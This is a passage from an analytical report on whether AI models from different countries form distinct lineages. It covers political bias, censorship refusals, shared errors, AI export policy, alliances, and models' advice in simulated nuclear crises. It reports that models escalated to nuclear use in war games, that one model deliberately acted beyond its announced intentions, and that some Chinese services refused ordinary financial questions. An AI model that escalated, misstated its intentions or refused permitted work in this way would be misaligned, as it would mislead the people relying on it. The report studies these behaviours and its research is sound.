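All the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024, so today's frontier models may behave differently. The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where Chinese developers' preferences are probably strongest. Because developers disclose little about their post-training, outsiders cannot tell whether Alibaba wanted Qwen to favour China or produced the preference while training for something else.

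### Identical policies with different backers

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four larger models to score two proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Each prompt said that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the proposal, and nothing else changed. The models gave only a number in half of the experiment and added a short reason in the other half. The table shows the average score without reasons, followed by the average with them.

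| Model | US backing | EU backing | Chinese backing | Russian backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 → 82.2 | 78.6 → 82.5 | 66.6 → 70.2 | 63.2 → 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 → 72.0 | 72.0 → 72.0 | 54.5 → 53.9 | 56.9 → 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 → 85.0 | 83.0 → 81.2 | 49.9 → 69.2 | 36.2 → 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 → 74.8 | 83.5 → 74.5 | 84.8 → 61.5 | 81.0 → 47.8 |

The three American models gave Chinese and Russian backing lower scores whether or not they had to give reasons. DeepSeek scored all four backers about the same until it had to give reasons. It then scored Chinese backing 13 points below American backing, a slightly bigger gap than GPT-5's, and wrote that China's support might raise concerns about data sharing and trust.

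One would not expect this from a model loyal to its maker's country. Similarly, in Bladon and Bent's tests, the Chinese model GLM's score went from −0.10 to −2.47 after it wrote out its reasoning. Both models may have learned their arguments about Chinese technology and foreign policy largely from Western text, but neither study tests this explanation. Anyone checking a model for national bias would need to test it both with and without having it write out its reasoning.

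A lower score can reflect reasonable caution rather than prejudice, since it can be sensible to ask who backs a system that collects reports of cyberattacks. Claude's scores fit that explanation fairly well. It scored Chinese backing 8 points below American backing for the customs platform and about 27 points below for the cyber system. Gemini's scores don't fit it, because Russian backing lowered even the customs platform's score by 48.5 points. The experiment shows that such effects exist but not how common they are, because it used only two proposals, ten runs for each combination and one Chinese model.

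### Public figures, historical disputes and UN votes

People ask chatbots about other people more often than they ask them to score policies. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positively the writer seemed to view the person. To find patterns, they labelled the figures from a set of 61 political tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union.

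Western models were the most positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, and Chinese models were especially critical of people who opposed the Chinese state. Buyl and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the maker and the language differed, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

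Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated people with progressive views more favourably, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, gave higher ratings to supporters of national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Baidu's model leaned more towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's Qwen more towards the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues think this may reflect the markets the two companies want to serve. One weakness of their method is that each model rated its own descriptions, so two models could write equally favourable accounts of a person and still rate them differently.

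Other tests don't find that models side with their home countries. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models two national accounts of the same historical event and let them choose one, both or neither. In disputes between the United States and China, Russia's GigaChat-Max chose the American account 71% of the time. It also preferred the American account in most disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union. A larger Qwen 2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, most often called the American and Chinese accounts equally correct. It chose the American account in 31% of those disputes and the Chinese one in 21%.

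That looks odd beside the small Qwen 2.5 model that sided with China at 18 to 1, but the tasks differ. Bladon and Bent described the same conduct and changed only the countries' names, whereas Salnikov and colleagues asked the models to judge arguments without saying whose they were. When they did name the country behind each account, Qwen and GigaChat-Max both answered "equally correct" 62% of the time, which suggests that the names made them cautious rather than patriotic. The study had only 14 Chinese-American events, so small differences mean little. In the same disputes, all four models chose the Chinese account at least 93% of the time when told to answer as a Chinese patriot, so one line in a prompt can outweigh whatever preference a developer has trained in.

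Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had models vote as delegates on 5,602 United Nations resolutions from 1946 to 2012. Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT all tended to disagree with China's actual votes. Gemini agreed less with the United States than with nearly all of the 200 delegations in the data. In another test, the models judged the political leaning of American news articles. The two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, made statistically indistinguishable mistakes on race, immigration and abortion. This resemblance could come from similar training data, copying or something else.

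### Does the maker or the language matter more?

Lim and Röttger (2026) compared the two influences directly in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, half concerning the United States and half China, with every prompt in both English and Chinese. Another model, Gemini, rated each text from wholly favourable to wholly critical after Lim and Röttger had checked its judgements against those of human readers.

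The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two mixes of stances differ, with 0 meaning they are identical. The average divergence was 0.0663 when the language changed but the makers' country stayed the same, and 0.0559 when the country changed but the language stayed the same. Language therefore had a slightly larger effect overall. It mattered most on Chinese issues, while the makers' country mattered more on American ones.

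Results for the Chinese issues show how much the language can change:

| Model | Wholly favourable, English | Wholly favourable, Chinese | Wholly critical, English | Wholly critical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% | 11.9% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% | 20.2% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

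Both American models wrote wholly favourable texts about China more often in Chinese than either Chinese model did in English. In both languages, GPT-4o-mini's overall mix of stances on Chinese issues was closer to that of each Chinese model than to that of Llama, the other American model. On American issues, the Chinese and American models differed much more clearly in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, DeepSeek and Qwen were each mostly or wholly critical in about 30% of their texts, compared with 8% for GPT-4o-mini and 16% for Llama.

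The language effect is less consistent in Bladon and Bent's tests. Five of the seven chat models favoured China more when the prompt was in Chinese, but on average the change was not reliably larger than in the base models. Mistral favoured France only when the prompt was in French, with its score rising from −1.46 to +0.45.

Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, tested eight much newer models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3, on a task that seems unrelated to politics. They asked, in 17 languages, for a recipe in the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour". They didn't name the language, so a model that translated the recipe had to guess. All eight chose Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, and Arabic for requests in Hebrew.

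The four Chinese models chose very similar languages, which is some of the best recent evidence of a national cluster. But when GPT-5 translated the recipe, its choices were closer to the Chinese models' than to those of Claude and Gemini, and Mistral Large's choices were unlike any other model's. No model defaulted to its maker's language. The abstract claims that Chinese models resolve conflicts "silently". That is true of Qwen, but Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM-5 were among the models that explained their choices most often. The results are descriptive, with no statistical tests, so the clusters may not appear in a larger sample.

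### Refusals, omissions and filters

The clearest national difference is that Chinese models refuse more questions about Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions concerned people and events that the Chinese government censors. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%.

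Omissions and false answers are harder for a user to notice than refusals. One Chinese model described internet censorship as managing the internet by law and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, was a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But the rate was only about 8% for Baichuan and ChatGLM, which are also Chinese.

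In Pan and Xu's study, the maker's country had a much bigger effect than the language of the prompt. Lim and Röttger found the reverse, but they measured the stance of texts that the models agreed to write, and refusals were rare in their tests. Pan and Xu also found that the gap between countries shrank on less sensitive Chinese topics, which is hard to explain by weaker technology. They think China's content rules are an important cause, but caution that their comparison cannot prove it. Most of their models date from 2023, with only DeepSeek and GPT-4o from 2025.

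Newer tests still find political refusals, but these vary widely. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help to spread political claims, including 50 that criticise China but have a factual basis. Ten of the 19 models tested treated these claims much like other political topics. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with them (83%) than with harmless political claims (70%). Models from two Chinese laboratories seemed good at resisting propaganda partly because they avoided political subjects altogether.

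Such refusals can be very rare in ordinary work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) counts 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese providers, and none by other models. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions on its native service, six of them about Nintendo, apparently by mistake. It answered all 20 through another route, so the refusals evidently came from a filter on the native service.

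Some developers outside China also limit political answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused most often in Russian, which suggests rules for a domestic audience. But Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek in Arabic, so a high refusal rate in one language isn't proof of domestic censorship. Answers also vary with the government being discussed. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that models were more likely to support permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protests under repressive ones.

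### Shared mistakes and similar prose

Two models that answer a question correctly will agree whatever their history, so agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of similarity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On a test with three wrong options per question, two models that both made a mistake chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a harder test, taken by 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

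Sharing a developer increased the agreement surprisingly little, by about 2 percentage points in the first set of models and nearly 7 in the second, where sharing an architecture added almost 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. Kim and colleagues did not compare countries, but if a shared developer adds so little, a shared country probably adds less, at least on exam questions.

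Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People taking the same test would also tend to pick them. If the answer key contains an error, two good models will both give the right answer and appear to share a mistake, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

Correlated errors between models have practical effects. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. A government that checks one model's work with a model from another country may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

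Models also seem to produce similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes an experiment in which 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. The answers apparently fell into just two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The wider study includes models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, so the similarity is not limited to one country's developers.

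Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer American models and re-examined answers from 43 of the original study's models. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in about 80% of the newer answers and 90% of the older ones, while weaving appeared in only 3% of the older ones. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

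Their more serious objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. But neither study collected answers from people, so nobody knows whether human writers would have chosen rivers just as often.

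Such similarities probably come partly from shared training text, which can carry one state's views into another country's models. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. Several versions of Claude and GPT reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media between 3% and nearly 10% of the time. This may be one reason American models write more favourably about China when prompted in Chinese.

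### Do models converge internally?

Some researchers compare models' internal workings instead of their answers. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and tends to give related inputs similar lists. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared picture of the world, even if their designs and training data differ. If this is right, the differences between models trained on Korean and American corpora should shrink as the models improve.

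One way to test the idea is to check whether two models consider the same things similar. For each of n items, researchers find the k items whose representations are closest to it in model A, then do the same in model B, and calculate the average overlap:

overlap = (1/n) · Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, unrelated models would score about 1%. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the whole pattern of similarities, not just the nearest neighbours.

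Large models can score high on these measures by chance. They have more layers, for example, so a researcher looking for the best match between layers is more likely to find one by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by working out what scores would arise by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), agreement about which items were near neighbours still grew with model size after the correction, but the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared, so the models did not come to agree on how far apart the items were.

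In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that the measures disagree because they test different kinds of agreement, some more demanding than others. The training procedure and objective determine which kinds appear reliably across independently trained models. This would help explain how models with no common ancestor can come to resemble each other, since most national developers use similar methods.

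Two models that agree fully about neighbours could still differ widely in how they treat political subjects. Both may place a Hong Kong activist close to other activists, but one may praise her while the other refuses to discuss her.

### Which traits differ by country?

| Trait | What it varies with most | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on subjects that China censors | The maker's country, and the filters of the service that runs the model | Strong for older models, mixed for newer ones |
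| Favour towards a named country | The developer and the form of the question | Strong for Qwen 2.5, weak as a general rule |
| Stance on Chinese issues | The language of the prompt | Good, but from four models |
| Stance on American issues | The maker's country, especially in Chinese | Good, but from the same four models |
| Views of public figures | Region, language and company | Broad, but from 2024 models |
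| Mistakes on exam questions | Little by company; no test by country | Strong that models share them, less so on why |
| Ideas in creative writing | No test by country; one idea often dominates | Moderate, with no human comparison |

The national differences are mostly political, and developers can produce them without starting a separate lineage. Developers have less reason to vary models' mistakes or creative writing by country, and the tests of these traits show no sign of a national split. A direct comparison of, say, Chinese and American models' errors would be a better test.

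Evidence on national models from middle powers is thin. Buyl and colleagues tested the most of these models, including the Emirati Jais, the Saudi Silma, the German Teuken, the Israeli Jamba and two of Mistral's models. Jais and Silma were at the conservative and nationalist end of the range. Teuken, whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, stood out at the progressive end in French and Spanish. These models seem to express distinctive views, but several are small, and a weak model can give unusual answers because it has less knowledge. The more recent recipe study included Mistral Large, which behaved unlike both the American and the Chinese models.

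None of these tests included South Korea's finalists, Switzerland's Apertus or Singapore's SEA-LION. SEA-LION would be especially useful to study because its latest version is based on Qwen3, which anyone can download. Asking both models the same questions in several Southeast Asian languages would show how much a national programme had changed the foreign model's behaviour.

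## What would separate lineages mean for rivalry, alliances and crises?

A country that builds on foreign AI takes on another country's political leanings and gives the supplier some say over what it can run, repair and replace. The United States and China both want to be that supplier, but many of the countries they court would prefer to depend on neither.

### The contest to supply other countries

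In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". It directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The government would support the best packages with diplomacy and finance. The department launched the programme that October by asking industry how it should work.

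The Biden administration had taken nearly the opposite approach. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 rationed American chips (Frazier 2025, *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*). Eighteen close allies had nearly unrestricted access, 25 adversaries had almost none, and most of the world faced a cap. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it.

A complete package is convenient, but it creates dependence at every layer. If a ministry later wants a different model, it may also have to replace the applications and security tools that came with the old one. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 illustrated this risk. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based on a workshop held days later, reports that foreign reactions centred on an American "kill switch".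 The memo also casts doubt on Washington's ability to carry out a complex export strategy. The main US financing bodies, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, are hard to use for this, so American products sell mostly on their quality.

Chinese companies compete partly by giving away open-weight models such as Qwen and Kimi, which leave buyers less dependent on their suppliers for models. Chinese suppliers can still gain influence through other parts of the AI supply chain, such as cloud services. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, promotes Arabic models and independence from both the United States and China, while Huawei Cloud supports the Saudi government's own cloud use.

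Three days after Trump signed his order, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It would not supply any AI itself, but it could make Chinese products the default choice in member countries by training officials and promoting technical standards based on those products. This dependence would build up slowly, and no supplier could end it overnight.

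### Does buying sovereignty only move the dependence?

The United Arab Emirates will host the first foreign site of Stargate, the data-centre project led by OpenAI. Chatham House puts the Abu Dhabi cluster at one gigawatt and says the Emirates secured the deal with cheap electricity and public wealth. They gain computers on their own soil, but the chips and OpenAI's models remain subject to American export rules, so the Emirates will depend on foreign licences and suppliers instead of a foreign data centre.

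The new dependence can still be an improvement. Installed chips keep working if sales stop, and a supplier with a large investment in Abu Dhabi has something to lose from a dispute. The Stanford programme suggests that such leverage may deter a cut-off. Critical minerals, valuable local data and a very large market can also provide leverage. But a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because a supplier that has been pressured will look for alternatives.

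Frazier worries more about countries that try to escape dependence. He argues that "strong" sovereignty, meaning a fully domestic stack, would lead governments to treat AI mainly as a military asset. Money and talent would flow to secret projects, open-source work would suffer, and each country's defensive measures would alarm the others. Mutual alarm is plausible, but the prediction about open source has not come true so far. American and Chinese companies were still releasing capable open-weight models in 2026, partly because these models help them win users abroad.

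### Pooling among middle powers

Smaller countries can share the cost of an alternative. Chatham House cites OpenEuroLLM and Singapore's SEA-LION as examples of regional efforts. The Stanford programme discusses a more ambitious "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, whose members would agree on common standards for buying AI and pool their purchasing power.

Each government has a reason to wait for the others, however. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, model a similar problem in NATO, where members would resist pressure from their strongest ally only if enough others joined them. A simplified version of their condition fits the third stack. A country should join if

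B − K/m > W

where B is the stack's yearly value to that country, K its total yearly cost, m the number of members sharing the cost equally, and W the value of the best deal the country could get on its own from Washington or Beijing.

Suppose the stack costs $12 billion a year, split equally among its members, and is worth $3 billion to each, while an American deal is worth $1 billion. Joining is worth more than the American deal only if there are at least seven members. If Washington doubles the value of its offer, the coalition needs thirteen. A great power could therefore break up the project by improving its offers to a few members, without threatening anyone. The Stanford programme thinks Washington might well do this if it saw the third stack as a challenge to American security.

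Real members would not benefit equally. France, which has Mistral, would gain more from a European stack than a smaller country with no AI industry, which would exchange dependence on American companies for dependence on French ones. But the smaller country would have a vote on how the coalition ran the stack, and it has no vote on US policy.

### What allies lose and gain

Armed forces that fight together need to agree on what is happening. Suppose Norway, Britain and the United States each ask a different model whether Russian troop movements are an exercise or preparations for an attack, and the answers conflict. Officers must then work out whether the evidence, the instructions or the models caused the disagreement. Norwegian law might stop Norway's officers from sharing the original sensor data, and only people with an American clearance might be allowed to use a model trained on American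 secrets. In that case, the allies could compare the models' conclusions but not check how each model reached its own.

Testing would also become a burden. If each of NATO's 32 members had its own system and tested it against every other member's, they would have 496 pairs to test (32 × 31 ÷ 2), and each new version would need 31 new tests. A common standard for data and messages would reduce this to one set of tests per system. The systems could then exchange information, but they might still interpret it differently.

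The F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many allies fly, is a documented case of this trade-off outside AI. Turkey was a partner in the programme and made parts for the plane. In July 2019 it began taking delivery of Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and within days the United States expelled it from the programme, arguing that the Russian system could gather intelligence on the aircraft. An ally that ran Chinese AI on networks connected to American ones might face the same choice between suppliers.

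Frazier reports that in early 2025, Canada and other countries became wary of buying F-35s because they would depend on American maintenance. He also cites Senator Mark Warner's concern that junior staff at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, might gain access to American AI systems and alter them. That possibility gave allies reason to doubt such systems in joint defence. Both examples are signs of distrust, but neither shows that a joint operation has failed.

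Having several AI suppliers protects an alliance in two ways. If one government withdraws a model, other members may still have theirs. An attacker who learns to deceive one model will not automatically be able to deceive the others. The second benefit is smaller if different models make the same mistakes, as they often do on exam questions.

Frazier proposes tiered agreements in which countries share AI by default and must justify any refusal. Partners that accept more transparency and inspections would get more advanced technology, perhaps including preferential access to chips. He concedes that members would have to give up some domestic control. Like any contract for access, such an agreement would also need to bind the supplier's government.

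### Do models from different countries give different advice?

Researchers have tested models as advisers to governments and as players in simulated crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), found that models escalated even in scenarios that began without conflict. GPT-4 was among the most cautious and GPT-3.5 among the most aggressive, although OpenAI made both. Those models are obsolete, but later studies also found large differences between models from the same company or country.

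*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Substituting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions. Five of the models were American, one was French and one was Chinese. Only the escalation scenarios produced statistically significant differences. China's Qwen2 and the smaller of two Llama models recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most restrained.

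The smaller Llama chose force at a 26% higher rate than the larger one from the same company, and France's Mixtral did not differ significantly from Claude or the larger Llama. Comparing only Qwen2 and GPT-4o would leave out these results and make the difference between the two look national.

The advice also varied with the country receiving it. When the only options were force and no force, Qwen2, Gemini and the smaller Llama each recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. American and Chinese models shared this tendency, which may come from what they learned about how these countries behave. All the questions were in English.

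Several of the same researchers have since tested newer models on nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave 151 scenarios to four American and four Chinese models. They varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models advised a nuclear-armed state whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

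Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often (8% of the time) and Zhipu's GLM most often (23%), though both are Chinese. Almost all these choices were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, though it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. On arms control, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate most often, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 were the most cooperative, so both pairs included one Chinese and one American model.

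The models often changed their minds when they received the same prompt again:

| Model | Maker's country | Same answer in all five runs | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 36% | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
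| Qwen3 | China | 37% | 27% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |

The last column may show a national difference. On average, the Chinese models gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 30% of prompts, compared with about 18% for the American ones. But chance could explain this gap, since eight of the 70 possible ways to split the models into two groups of four (11%) give one at least as large.

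Which state the models were advising had a bigger effect. Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Such differences are not necessarily errors, because real nuclear doctrines differ. The prompt's language may matter too. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

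Adl and Williams compare American, Chinese and European models in a simulated dispute over Greenland, in which eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. They report that the three Chinese models, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, differed from the others as a group. Kimi escalated most often, in 37.5% of its moves, followed by GLM at 32.4%. But the American model Grok escalated almost as often as GLM, and both Grok and France's Mistral Large 3 (27.8%) escalated more often than DeepSeek (25.2%).

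These figures deserve little weight. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of their 3,615 games as mock runs, in which a stand-in program made the moves, and they could not confirm that a real model played any of the Danish or Chinese-language games. Their main tests use only the English games, but 317 of those 2,572 were also mock runs. The tests also treat thousands of moves as separate evidence about nationality, although they cover only three Chinese developers.

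The results on prompt wording are more consistent. All eight models became more aggressive when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English games, the overall escalation rate rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. The rate was 10.9% with a prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

### Nuclear crises between models

An adviser that answers one question does not have to deal with an opponent's response. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, therefore had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation made an action more aggressive than the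 player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident.

All three models are American, so Payne's study cannot test for national differences, but it shows how differently models from one country can behave. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident intensified an already extreme choice.

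GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all of them, compared with 17% of the games without one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

The type of experiment seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its multiple-choice answers in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear study, but it resorted to nuclear use in most of Payne's games. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions and counts as nuclear use if any one of them is. Still, a model that looks cautious when answering isolated questions may not stay cautious against an aggressive opponent.

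### Misreading and shared error

One argument is that separate lineages would make crises more dangerous because each side would find the other's systems harder to predict. In Payne's games, the models misread each other several times. In one case, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, apparently on purpose, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control.

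These misunderstandings arose between models from the same country, which suggests that dangerous misreadings can happen without a foreign lineage. They do not show whether a foreign lineage would make such misreadings more likely.

The opposing argument is that similar systems may share the same escalatory error. Payne's models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. If two governments rely on advisers with this flaw, neither adviser will suggest a compromise that could end the crisis. The models also used nuclear weapons against copies of themselves. Each played one such game, and nuclear use began on turn 4 between the two Claudes, turn 6 between the two GPTs and turn 1 between the two Geminis. Three games are too few to establish a pattern. A better test would check whether models forecast copies of themselves more accurately than they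 forecast other models.

Some simulations can test only the second argument. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, the same model controls every country in a given simulation, which can reveal a shared tendency but not a misunderstanding between different models.

A simple calculation shows why both arguments can be right. Suppose each side's system has a probability p of mistaking an exercise for an attack, and ρ measures how strongly the two systems' errors go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Then

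P(both err) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

P(at least one errs) = 2p − P(both err)

With p = 10%, the results are:

| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | Identical errors (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides err | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| At least one side errs | 19% | 14.5% | 10% |

Different systems are more dangerous than identical ones if one false alarm is enough to start a war, because there are more chances for one of them to fail. They are safer if the other side can still calm the crisis by reading it correctly. There may be time for that early in a crisis, but when missiles could arrive within minutes, a single error may be enough to start a war.

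Predictability also depends on factors other than ancestry, such as whether a rival can test the model. The Pentagon can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it thousands of times, but China cannot do the same with a closed American one. Even so, a rival's army would probably use a private, retrained version, and testing even a perfect copy would show only how likely each answer was if the answers changed from run to run.

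### From experiments to real commands

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues' nuclear study. An AI system could still influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting the list of options. The experiments are more relevant to these advisory uses than to a machine that launches weapons, but they did not include real commanders using the advice.

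None of these studies tested a military system as an army would set it up, with its own instructions, secret documents and software. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* uses models from three companies with Pentagon contracts and calls it plausible that their risks would persist after retraining for military use. Retraining could weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to escalate, which is a reason to test the retrained versions.

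Multiple-choice questions also rule out answers that a diplomat would normally consider. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of nuclear prompts, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. All 14 such answers on arms control proposed conditional cooperation. The high refusal rates of GLM and Gemini may therefore partly reflect the lack of a conditional option. Payne's simulation allowed far more choices, but it also gave the leaders personalities, including one described as unpredictable, which may have encouraged some of the erratic play.

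Few human results are available for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with one human participant in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. For the first American diplomatic move, Qwen and the human both proposed a summit, while ChatGPT and Gemini proposed a phone call with Chinese officials. A single choice is very weak evidence about nationality or judgement. A more useful experiment would give officers from allied countries the same simulated crisis, with advice from the same model or from different ones, and record what they decided.

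Models can give different answers to the same prompt, which is a practical problem whatever their origin. In the nuclear study, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from prompts that also produced a non-nuclear answer. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice.

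## Can safety rules cover systems under separate national control?

Whether separate lineages make AI safer depends on how many systems have to fail before someone is harmed. Having several lineages protects against harms that happen only if every system fails, but each new developer adds to the danger when a single failure is enough.

### Are many lineages safer than few?

Suppose each of n systems fails independently with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance that at least one of them has one is about 40%. To bring that down to 5%, each developer would have to cut its risk to about 0.5%.

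Real systems share some of their errors. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that with probability ρ all the systems succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they fail independently. Then

P(all fail) = ρp + (1 − ρ)pⁿ

P(at least one fails) = ρp + (1 − ρ)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

For two systems, this matches the earlier example of rival armies misreading an exercise, where a correlation of 0.5 raised the chance of a joint error from 1% to 5.5%. The same correlation raises the chance that all ten developers fail from about one in ten trillion to 2.5%, and lowers the chance that at least one fails from 40% to 23%. Even a small correlation therefore removes most of the protection variety seems to offer. Some correlation is likely, since models from rival companies often make the same mistakes and many national models are adapted from the same few open-weight ones.

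| Harm | What has to fail | Effect of more independent systems |
|---|---|---|
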